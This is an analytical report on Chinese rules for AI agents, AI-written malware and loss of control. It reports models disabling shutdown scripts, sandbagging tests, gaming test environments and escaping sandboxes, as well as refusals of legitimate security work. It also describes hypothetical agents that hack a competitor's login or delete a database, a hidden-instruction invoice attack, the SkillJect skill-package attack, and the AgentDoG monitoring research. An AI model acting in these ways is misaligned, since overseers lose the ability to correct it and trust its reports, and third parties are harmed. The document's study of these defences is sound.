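Until then, the closest official advice is a TC260 practice guide for organizations that deploy or use agents built on large models. TC260 consulted on it from 31 March to 15 April and issued it on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). The consultation opened less than three weeks after MIIT's OpenClaw advice. *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from USITO, a trade association of American technology companies, says the guide is also for individuals. It describes the guide as helping users assess, deploy, operate and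 decommission agents securely, in line with the Cybersecurity Law, the two data laws and the regulations on network data security.

An agent that nobody uses any more may still hold working passwords, yet decommissioning is easy to neglect. The AIIA guide, which covers much the same life cycle, makes the vague duty to shut an agent down properly testable. The user lists every key and token the agent held, revokes them, and then tries a revoked key to confirm that the system rejects it.

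The July guidelines are advisory, like TC260's other practice guides. But the Personal Information Protection Law still applies if a company's badly configured agent leaks customers' data.

### Agents that deal with other agents

On 29 July, TC260 released two more draft practice guides for comment until 12 August, one on AI browsers and one on interactions between agents. According to USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026), they advise browser providers, agent service providers and companies that supply tools to agents. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) calls the interaction guide a draft standard and its contents "requirements", but the same summary also calls them recommended safeguards. Because it is a practice guide, it would be advisory even in its final form. As of August, Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed no final version.

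The interaction draft covers identity authentication, access control, secure communication, risk management, the registration and discovery of agents, and tool calls. It also addresses impostors, unauthorized access and "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent makes something up and others treat it as fact. Mondaq gives a similar example from medicine, in which someone corrupts a knowledge base, a treatment agent adjusts drug regimens accordingly, and a care-coordination agent passes the wrong regimen on to many patients. The care-coordination agent could do this without exceeding its permissions, so the messages between agents have to be checked as well as their identities and access rights.

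MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* notes that the draft guide resembles the project for a mandatory standard. TC260 is responsible for both, so wording from the guide may later appear in the binding standard, though the drafters are not obliged to reuse it.

In October, DoNews reported that MIIT had consulted on a list of planned industry standards. One would cover security for the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol that connects models to outside tools and data. Another would classify the interfaces that agents use.

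### The November convention

The Self-Discipline Convention of 4 November is a set of industry promises that its 20 signatories presented at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to Lianhe Zaobao, its eight measures range from trust systems and shared infrastructure to user protection. The signatories promise monitoring, circuit breakers, risk assessment and control of agents' behaviour, and undertake to resist the use of agents for fraud, ticket scalping and other black- or grey-market business.

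Users are to keep final control over "important matters" (重要事项). This seems narrower than the Opinions, which give users the final say on decisions that an agent takes by itself. The signatories promise open interfaces and a clear division of authorization and responsibility when agents from different companies work together. Keeping that promise should reduce disputes over whether one company's agent may operate another company's app.

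Lianhe Zaobao mentions no thresholds or test methods, and without them it would be difficult to show that a signatory had broken its commitment. The state may have to set firmer criteria. On 4 December, Legal Daily published an article by the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu about the new five-year plan for national informatization, which calls for better assessment and filing of agents. Officials will need criteria for assessing agents, which gives the drafters of the mandatory standard a reason to finish on time.

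### Following one hidden instruction

The example of the trading company's office agent shows what the recommended controls can do. Suppose a supplier's PDF invoice contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent email the company's customer list to an outsider. The controls below come from the AIIA guide, but their application to this case is an inference.

The provider should filter the model's input. A filter may detect a crude command to ignore earlier instructions, but it is less likely to detect a malicious instruction that reads like ordinary office business.

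Permission limits apply the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that clears an inbox and pays invoices does not need the customer database, so if an attacker gets it to request the customer list, the request fails even if nobody has recognized the attack. The limits do not prevent this if the company gave the agent broad access for convenience, or if the customer list is attached to an old email in the same inbox.

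If the agent gets hold of the list, it still needs a way to send it out. Wei and colleagues recommend a whitelist of tools and interfaces, with high-risk tools switched off by default and limits on what data an interface may transmit. These measures would stop the agent from using an unknown file-sharing service, but not necessarily from emailing the list, since an office agent needs its email tool. The company would also have to restrict the recipients or contents of emails.

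A whitelist also depends on its tools doing only what their documentation describes. Concordia AI describes an experimental attack called SkillJect, in which researchers hid malicious code in the helper scripts of skill packages for coding agents. An innocent-looking instruction in the documentation triggered the code. The attack succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts across four language models, compared with 11 per cent for simple direct injection. An administrator who read only the documentation could easily approve such a package.

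The request for human confirmation comes just before the agent sends the email. Wei and colleagues include sending sensitive data outside the organization among the high-risk operations that need a person's approval, along with transferring money and changing important files. The employee has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong if the request shows the outside address and the attachment, but she will probably approve it if it says only that the agent wants to reply to a supplier. The system will ask her only if it recognizes the list as sensitive.

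Logging is the last control, and it does not prevent attacks by itself. The guide calls for tamper-proof records of user instructions, conversations, tool calls and system operations, and for key logs to be kept for at least six months. It also calls for alerts on unusual outside connections and on sensitive data leaving the system. An alert might let the security team cut the agent off before it sends a second email. Afterwards, the log should show that the agent opened the invoice, searched for customers and then sent a message that nobody had requested. Wei and colleagues warn that it is hard for traditional log audits to cover an agent's long chains of decisions. A log that recorded the email but not the invoice would not show what caused the theft.

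### Testing whether the controls work

A voluntary guide that Xinhua's website and CAICT published with other organizations on 10 June is meant to check both whether a company has these controls and whether they work. It sorts assistant-type agents into five security levels, from basic compliance at L1 to defence against sophisticated, persistent attackers at L5. The levels grade how well agents are protected, not how autonomous they are. Assessors review documents, inspect configurations and carry out penetration tests, in which they attack the system themselves. According to Xinhua, the guide also calls for human review of every operation involving money in financial services. It recommends that agents draw on authoritative knowledge bases, which is convenient for Xinhua, whose report on the guide presents the agency's own material as a suitable source.

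In July, four employees of China Mobile, one of the drafters of the mandatory standard, also proposed 55 metrics for evaluating the security of AI agents (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*). The metrics fall under four headings and would be tested through static checks, dynamic checks and simulated attacks. The employees submitted the proposal as an informational draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that writes internet standards. The draft has no official standing in China, but it may indicate what China Mobile will suggest for the mandatory standard.

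AgentDoG, from Shanghai AI Lab, is the Chinese research project most directly relevant to the hidden instruction. It is a set of models that monitor other agents, flag unsafe behaviour and diagnose where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. In the invoice case, a correct diagnosis would identify the PDF as the source, unauthorized disclosure as the failure and loss of customer data as the harm. The released versions have 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for many companies to run themselves.

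To test such monitors, the researchers built ATBench, a collection of 500 agent trajectories checked by people. A trajectory records all of an agent's actions, including its tool calls, so ATBench can test a monitor on a whole sequence of steps rather than on single answers. The trajectories involve about 1,575 different tools, roughly three per trajectory, so the benchmark covers many tools but cannot examine most of them in depth.

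According to Concordia AI's summary, the researchers report that AgentDoG significantly outperformed existing guardrail models and diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models that their makers have since replaced. The result is promising, but the same team built both the monitor and the benchmark. With 500 cases in the benchmark, a score of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, so small differences between monitors could be due to chance. A regulator that wanted to use such a test to decide market access would need more cases, and would have to keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train their agents to pass.

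## Malicious code written by or with AI

Chinese law deals with malicious code mainly by punishing the people who make, supply or use it. It has far fewer rules on what an AI company must do to keep its model from writing such code, and very few on agents that attack a system without being asked. In October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed to stop the export of some AI attack tools.

### People who use AI to write malware

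The main offences are in two articles of the Criminal Law. Article 285 covers intrusion. Breaking into a computer system used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology is a crime in itself. With other systems, the crime is taking data or seizing control, and the circumstances must be serious. It is also an offence to supply programs designed specially for intrusion, or to supply any program to someone knowing they will use it to break in. The maximum sentence is seven years.

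Article 286 covers people who disrupt a system, delete or alter its data, or deliberately make or spread viruses and other destructive programs, if the consequences are serious. China's highest court and prosecutors defined "serious" in 2011. In most of these cases, illegal earnings of 5,000 yuan or losses of 10,000 yuan are enough. The maximum sentence is usually five years, but courts can impose longer sentences when the consequences are especially serious.

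Neither article mentions AI, so it makes little difference whether the offender typed the program or had a model write it.

The Cybersecurity Law covers similar conduct that is too minor to prosecute. It forbids intruding on networks, stealing data, supplying tools specially made for doing so, and providing technical support, advertising or payment services to people known to be doing it. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a revision of the law on 28 October 2025. The revision inserted two articles ahead of this ban, moving it from Article 27 to Article 29. One of the two, Article 20 on AI, adds no offence of using AI for attacks.

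A man might ask a coding model for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If he uses it on a company, he has made and spread a destructive program under Article 286, and his demand for money is extortion. If the police find the program on his laptop before he uses it, the case is harder because there are no serious consequences yet. Prosecutors would have to rely on the general rules on attempted crimes and preparation, and his conversation with the model might be the best evidence of his intent.

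In late 2023, Chinese state media reported that police had arrested four people for attacking a company in Hangzhou with ransomware that they had used ChatGPT to improve. The police could make the arrests under existing offences, but the arrests don't show how a court would weigh ChatGPT's contribution.

The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, but they focus on problems other than malicious code. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowhig, 2026) is a translation of an article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, who singles out face-swapping and voice cloning as the issues on which the opinions clarify the law.

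### What a provider must prevent

The 2023 measures on generative AI contain no express duty to stop a model from writing malicious code. They forbid content that statutes and administrative regulations prohibit, and their examples include incitement to subversion, terrorism, obscenity and false information. A regulator could argue that working ransomware is also prohibited content, but the drafters were plainly thinking of content that people read or watch.

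Article 14 of the measures is more useful here. It requires a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service to warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service. The provider must also keep records and report the matter. This duty begins when the provider discovers the activity, so a provider that looks for abuse takes on more work than one that doesn't. Criminal liability for helping a cybercriminal also depends on knowledge. A company has probably committed no crime if its model writes one virus for a stranger, but it may have committed one if it knows what a customer is doing and keeps selling him access.

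The recommended standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has no separate category for malicious code. Its annex sorts content risks into five groups, covering core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, the rights of others and the needs of specialised services. A provider can therefore test its model on thousands of politically sensitive questions and learn little about whether it writes malware. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, found that Chinese safety tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

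Since its first version in 2024, the Safety Framework has listed generating malicious code among the ways people could use AI for cyberattacks, but the framework is advisory. The Ministry of Public Security has also drafted a law on preventing cybercrime, which can't bind providers while it remains a draft.

Article 10 of the Opinions is the closest text for agents. In Geopolitechs' translation, the three agencies call for stronger security management "to prevent agents from being used for automated attacks", privacy violations, fraud and other crimes. The article sets no standard for judging whether a developer has done enough. The phrase "being used" also suggests a person with bad intentions, so an agent that attacks on its own fits better under Article 7, on behavioural guardrails, or Article 8, which lists loss of operational control among the risks to guard against.

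So a provider's legal exposure comes mostly from what it knows about its users. Chinese regulators have left it voluntary to test how often its model would help an attacker.

### How readily coding models helped

CAICT published the most detailed Chinese figures on 24 November 2025. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The tests covered both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. In each task, the model turned a description into code, rewrote existing code, or explained code in words.

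Writing code from a description produced the worst results. Non-experts obtained functional attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced prompts to get around safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They did somewhat better with requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, resisting in 53.7 per cent of cases. CAICT considered the explanation tasks less open to misuse, although the models made errors in those too.

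Overall, CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. It warned that coding models could enable large-scale cyberattacks without human operators.

A third of attempts is a lot for people without expertise. But the figures don't show how much the models added to what the same people could have found online, which is the comparison that matters most for policy. The figures also cover models on the market in 2025. Developers have since released stronger ones, and some have changed their safeguards.

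A model that can write attack code can't necessarily carry out an attack. Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, which tests whether models can find their way through networks of several machines, some with real defences. Seven leading models completed some simple tasks with a single vulnerability, but they did much worse in the larger networks, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

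Later reports cast doubt on that conclusion. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own models attacked third-party websites.

### The export-control draft

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, while a restricted one requires an eligibility review. The draft would prohibit the export of 14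 of the technologies and restrict the export of the other 26.

One planned ban covers "AI-driven malicious-code generation and mutation technology" (人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术). Mutation here means changing a program's form. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would only be restricted, according to a ministry Q&A that ITHome reprinted. The ministry doesn't explain why the two are treated differently. A likely reason is that companies need to find flaws in their own products, but few have a legitimate use for technology that generates malware.

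The ministry says it is worried that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get around national security defences. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the spokesperson also said the tools could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. An export ban does not prevent anyone from developing or keeping the technology inside China. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

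The draft also covers some of the strongest general models, whether or not anyone designed them for attacks. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three thresholds. An exporter would need a licence for a model's core technology, including its weights and underlying source code, if the model meets any one of them:

- training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that measure computing effort;
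- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is "world-leading" (全球领先水平).

No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs reached about a fifth of it. Four Chinese models exceeded the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. "World-leading" means ranking in the global top ten in public evaluations, on criteria that include overall performance, specialised abilities, how often people call the model, safety and training efficiency. The draft names no ranking body. A fairly small model might therefore need a licence because it ranked ninth in cybersecurity or did well on safety.

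Accounts of these thresholds differ. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes restrictions on models that pass the size or ranking test and were also trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. ChinaTalk does not mention the training data condition. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* treats sensitive data separately, as grounds for a complete ban. If the training data condition applies, many large models would be exempt.

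| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Export ban |
| Agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure | Export ban |
| Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Export ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Core technology of models that pass a size or ranking threshold | Restricted |
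| Open-source release of restricted AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The rules in the last rows leave gaps. A criminal abroad who sends requests to a Chinese model through an API, the interface that lets software call the model remotely, would receive code but no controlled technology. The generative AI measures wouldn't apply either, because they cover only services for the public in China. The remaining constraints are the provider's terms of use, the criminal law and whatever law applies where the customer lives.

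The treatment of public technology also limits the ban on malicious-code tools, because the controls would no longer apply to a method that a researcher has already published. A developer could hardly get an automatic licence for a new tool, since banned tools cannot be licensed.

It is also unclear whether the ban would cover ordinary coding models, many of which can write working attack code, according to CAICT's figures. If that ability were enough, the ban would cover much of China's open-source AI, contradicting the ministry's assurance that the vast majority of AI technologies could still be exported freely. The item presumably covers only technology built to write attack code. Until the final text clarifies this, cautious developers have a reason to make their models worse at writing malware.

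ITHome reported that the proposal was open for comment until 15 November, and Infobae still described it as a proposal on 17 November. One part, a registration requirement, has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use there, or let a foreign party take control of the technology's owner. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and expects the registration data to help the ministry decide what to license.

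Because the catalogue itself hasn't changed, the interim rule in the new announcement requires the exporter of an AI malware generator to register it, just like the exporter of a solar technology. The main obstacle to exporting such a generator is the existing ban on supplying intrusion tools.

### Developers reduce offensive abilities

Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest Qwen model, so outsiders can't download and modify the full version.

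The reporters connect these steps with the export draft, and the timing makes that plausible for Hy4. But Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and alerted organizations to vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing the weights in August, two months before the draft. Developers also had their own reasons to take such steps. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". Chinese companies also want to avoid being named in another report like the one about hackers in 14 countries.

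A company can weaken a model by training it to refuse to help with attacks, which leaves the knowledge in place behind a safeguard. It can also remove material on attacks from the training data, so that the model never learns some of what an attacker needs. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, favours the second method for open-weight models as a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but told Ding and Anderson that no existing method removes the risk completely.

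The second method also hinders defenders, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. A company can improve a model's defensive skills and reduce its offensive ones to some extent, for instance by training it to write patches but not attack programs, but a claim to have done both deserves independent testing. Repeating CAICT's 2025 tests on the new models would show whether non-experts still succeed in about a third of attempts.

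### Open weights

Rules on malicious code are hardest to apply to open-weight models. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix safeguards that fail. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that others run. Users can retrain the model in private until it stops refusing. CAICT measured how well models resist manipulation through prompts, but someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards without using such prompts.

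That is why hackers like these models, according to Ding and Anderson, and China has more at stake than most countries. DeepSeek's models are particularly popular with attackers, and Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world. Infobae reports that the South China Morning Post doubted whether reducing models' offensive abilities can work for long if anyone with enough equipment can download and change them.

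People who defend open weights reply that security teams benefit from the same freedom. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines to check confidential code without sending it to an outside company. A small firm can adapt the model to an old system that no large vendor supports. Commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate security work because a request looks like an attack, and honest users then give up, while criminals have other sources. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law supports part of this argument, since it also commits the state to using AI to improve network protection.

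The reply is convincing for models roughly as capable as those already in circulation. Withholding one more of them would deprive defenders of a tool and barely hinder attackers. The reply is less convincing for a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. An attacker can use a new flaw on the day the model finds it, and nobody can recall the weights while defenders write a fix and get thousands of users to install it. Hospitals and local governments are often slow to install fixes.

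Z.AI's approach with GLM-5.3 takes account of this delay. If a developer first uses its model to look for flaws and warns the organizations concerned, they can repair the worst ones before attackers get the same tool. No Chinese rule requires such a waiting period. The export draft would instead give companies that release technology as open source an automatic licence, so they could proceed as soon as they had registered. ChinaTalk sees an incentive to release models before the final rule takes effect, since it would not cover models that are already public.

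### A penetration tester

The rules also create difficulties for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's consent. If a bank hires a tester to break into its network and report what she finds, the bank's permission makes the intrusion lawful, regardless of her professional certificates. She should have that permission in writing, with a list of the systems she may touch. The bank can't consent on a supplier's behalf, so Article 285 may apply if she follows a connection into a supplier's network.

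The law is less clear about her tools. The test in the 2011 interpretation is whether a program can bypass a system's protections and obtain data or control without authorization. Much testing software can do this, and so can a script that a coding model writes for her in a minute. Using such a tool on the bank is fine, but posting it publicly could amount to supplying an intrusion tool, even if she meant it for other testers.

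Rules from 2021 bar private experts from selling previously unknown security flaws to police, spy agencies or companies, according to ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security*. ITPro also reported that anyone who finds a flaw must tell the government. But under the Chinese text, the product's maker must report the flaw to MIIT within two days, while the authorities encourage others to inform the maker. Someone who finds a flaw may not pass it to foreign organizations other than the maker while it is undisclosed.

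If her employer has built an AI system that finds vulnerabilities and wants to license it to a branch in Singapore, it already has to register the transfer. Under the October draft, it will probably need a licence once the revised catalogue takes effect. If the system also writes new malicious programs to test the bank's defences, that part could fall under the ban, however good the company's intentions. The ministry's Q&A contains no exception for security testing.

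### An agent that attacks unasked

The law is weakest when no person intended an attack. Suppose an employee tells an agent to collect the prices of all her company's competitors, and one competitor keeps its price list behind a login. The agent writes a program to bypass the login, copies the list and gives her a complete table.

If a person had done this on purpose, Article 285 would be the obvious charge, if the circumstances were serious enough. But the agent can't be the offender, because only people and organizations can commit crimes in China. The employee asked for prices and didn't know about the break-in. Articles 285 and 286 require intent. Chinese criminal law punishes carelessness only where a provision expressly makes it a crime, and neither article does. So neither an employee who merely trusted the agent too much nor a developer who tested it badly has committed either offence.

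This changes once someone knows what the agent is doing, because under the Criminal Law a person who foresees a harmful result and lets it happen also acts intentionally. If the company's security team sees the agent breaking into a competitor's system and leaves it running because the prices are useful, its members can no longer call the break-in an accident. An instruction such as "get the list, I don't care how" would put the employee in a similar position, particularly if the agent had broken into a system before.

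Administrative penalties are easier to impose. The company's agent did intrude on another network, which Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a party generally avoids a penalty if it can prove that it was not at fault, so the burden of proof is on the company. It would want to show that it limited the agent's permissions, blocked tools the task didn't need and reacted quickly to the first alert. The AIIA guide and the TC260 practice guides are voluntary, but they would help an official decide whether those precautions were reasonable.

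The competitor can also sue for its losses. Civil liability normally depends on fault, and a company that let an agent run code unsupervised would have trouble arguing that it had been careful. The company might try to pass the cost on to the developer by claiming that the agent was defective. That dispute would depend on details the Opinions do not settle, such as whether an instruction to collect prices authorized the agent to do more than read public web pages.

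## What loss of control means in Chinese texts

The agent that broke into a competitor's website for a price list was out of its company's control for a few minutes. The Chinese word for this is *shikong* (失控). Officials and researchers also use it for a far more extreme possibility, in which advanced AI gains resources or power and people can no longer restrain it.

Operational loss of control means that a deployed agent acts outside its authorization, or that its operator can no longer correct it. This already happens, and a company can owe damages or a fine for the results. Loss of human control, the extreme case, appears in advisory documents, speeches and research, but no binding Chinese rule explicitly addresses it.

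### Which texts use which sense

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) contains both senses of loss of control. Its passage on AI in finance, energy, transport and medicine mentions "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" alongside interruptions and declining performance. This is an engineering problem, such as a self-driving car that stops responding properly. The scenario in which AI tries to seize control from humans appears later, under a different heading.

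The Opinions of May 2026 use the operational sense. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. A company's security staff can look for all of these.

A third use of the phrase is easy to confuse with the other two. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes a warning in version 2.0 of the Safety Framework about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger in this case is that terrorists learn about these weapons from an AI system that works exactly as its user wants.

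| Text | What it refers to | Sense | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Systems that fail through misuse or attack; separately, AI that seizes control | Both | Advisory |
| Safety Framework 2.0, September 2025 | AI that seeks power after a "leap" in intelligence | Human control | Advisory |
| The Opinions, May 2026 | Agents that go wrong in operation | Operational | Policy document, no penalties |
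| Planned mandatory standard on agents | Loss of control over permissions, according to press reports | Operational | Binding once it takes effect |
| Safety Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Agents' behaviour; separately, escape from human control | Both | Advisory |

### Three versions of the Safety Framework

In 2024 the drafters wrote only one sentence about the extreme scenario, in which AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to take control from humans. They classed this as an ethical risk, along with discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children.

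The countermeasures for that group hardly fit the scenario. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in key sectors should have effective emergency controls. These might help against a power-seeking system, but only in those sectors. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 proposes registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but gives no figure. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework's first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual".

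Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added a step to the scenario: AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. If abilities grow gradually, a cautious government can wait for warning signs before tightening the rules. After a sudden leap there may be no time for that, so it should have the controls in place beforehand.

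The drafters also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, to the four from 2024. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, reported by The Straits Times, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab, quoted by China Daily, saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Under an appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with human control, people should keep the final decision.

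Even so, the extreme scenario did not become the government's main concern. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and point out that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. They expect that to continue.

TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the technical committee as the publisher, although China Daily attributed the document to the Chinese government. The CAC guided the work, and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre helped draft it. According to China Daily, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television that regulators may use the document as a benchmark.

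The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. According to the preface, AI already shows this trend, whereas the leap described in 2025 was only a future possibility. The preface gives no measurements to support this claim. It raises the question of whether the speed and direction of the technology could go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

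A less conspicuous but probably more important change is that version 3.0 treats acquiring outside resources without permission as an inherent risk of models, whereas the 2024 text described it as something that might happen in the future. The risk now appears under the heading "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may obtain system permissions and external resources without authorization or get round safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The passage doesn't mention self-awareness, which is sensible because a model can do all of these things whether or not it is conscious.

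A box in the text summarizes cases reported in the industry:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down, then changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task.
- Some recognized that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded on real systems outside.

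TC260 names no model or company and gives no rates. The last item closely resembles the incidents at American laboratories in the summer of 2026. In these examples the models were pursuing a task or a test score, and any power they sought was only a means to it. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety evaluations harder to trust.

Version 3.0 gives agents their own category and groups their risks under identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. Under cybersecurity, it describes an agent that has a legitimate task but forms its own intention to attack and carries it out, much like the one that collected prices. It also covers robots that work in groups, where one machine out of control can set off a chain of accidents.

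The second appendix, on managing the risks of agents, takes up about nine pages. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, compares it to personnel management. An agent receives an identity and minimum permissions, asks a human to approve high-risk operations, and loses its credentials when it is taken out of service. These measures address operational loss of control and assume that the agent stays inside the system that issues its permissions.

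The revised fifth principle combines both senses. It begins by describing the loss of control of agents' behaviour (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk and ends with the aim that AI should remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Escape from human control (脱离人类控制) also appears separately among the "derivative" risks, which otherwise concern AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. The drafters evidently still regard the two senses as different problems, but the behaviour described in the box connects them. A model that disables a shutdown script during a test causes little harm, yet it shows an ability that AI would need in the extreme scenario.

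### Leaders and regulators

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch both its intrinsic and its derivative risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so its selection of quotations favors that view.

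Xi also called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, the fifth principle of version 3.0 listed the same four in the same order. The speech doesn't bind any company, but it clearly influenced the people who write China's technical guidance.

It is less clear whose control Xi meant. In 2025, Sheehan and Singer described the fear in Beijing as AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control. OhmyNews similarly argues that China sees AI as dangerous when it escapes the order of state and society. On that reading, an agent that spreads banned political material is out of control even if it does what its user asked. This is a plausible account of political priorities, but it doesn't explain the passages on disabled shutdown scripts, which describe a technical failure that would worry any operator, regardless of politics.

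Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, gave a much more specific warning on 1 September. According to The Standard's version of the same Reuters report, Wang urged particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get round safety boundaries and attack real production systems outside. A sandbox is an isolated environment where developers can test software without endangering anything else. The warning came two weeks before version 3.0 and is about the same subject as the last item in that version's box.

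Chinese officials have been much less receptive to similar warnings from American companies. On 14 September, the day TC260 published version 3.0, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering". A China Daily editorial that day described calls by American AI executives for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's version of the Reuters report. But the next day Guo called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. Guo did not deny the risk, and the objection seems to be to the Americans' motives and to China's exclusion from their plans.

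### An agent that deletes a database

Mondaq gives the example of a development agent that passes a model's output straight to the command line and deletes a database. The definition covers this agent only in some circumstances, although most people would say it was out of control. If the agent had no permission to delete anything, it exceeded its authorization. If the company had given it full access and told it to tidy up the server, it arguably stayed within its authorization and did the job badly. If the company restores the data from a backup within an hour, the company can hardly claim it was unable to correct the agent. The Opinions don't define operational loss of control precisely enough to settle the matter.

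The agent gains nothing from the deletion and an administrator can switch it off, so no version of the story is a case of loss of human control.

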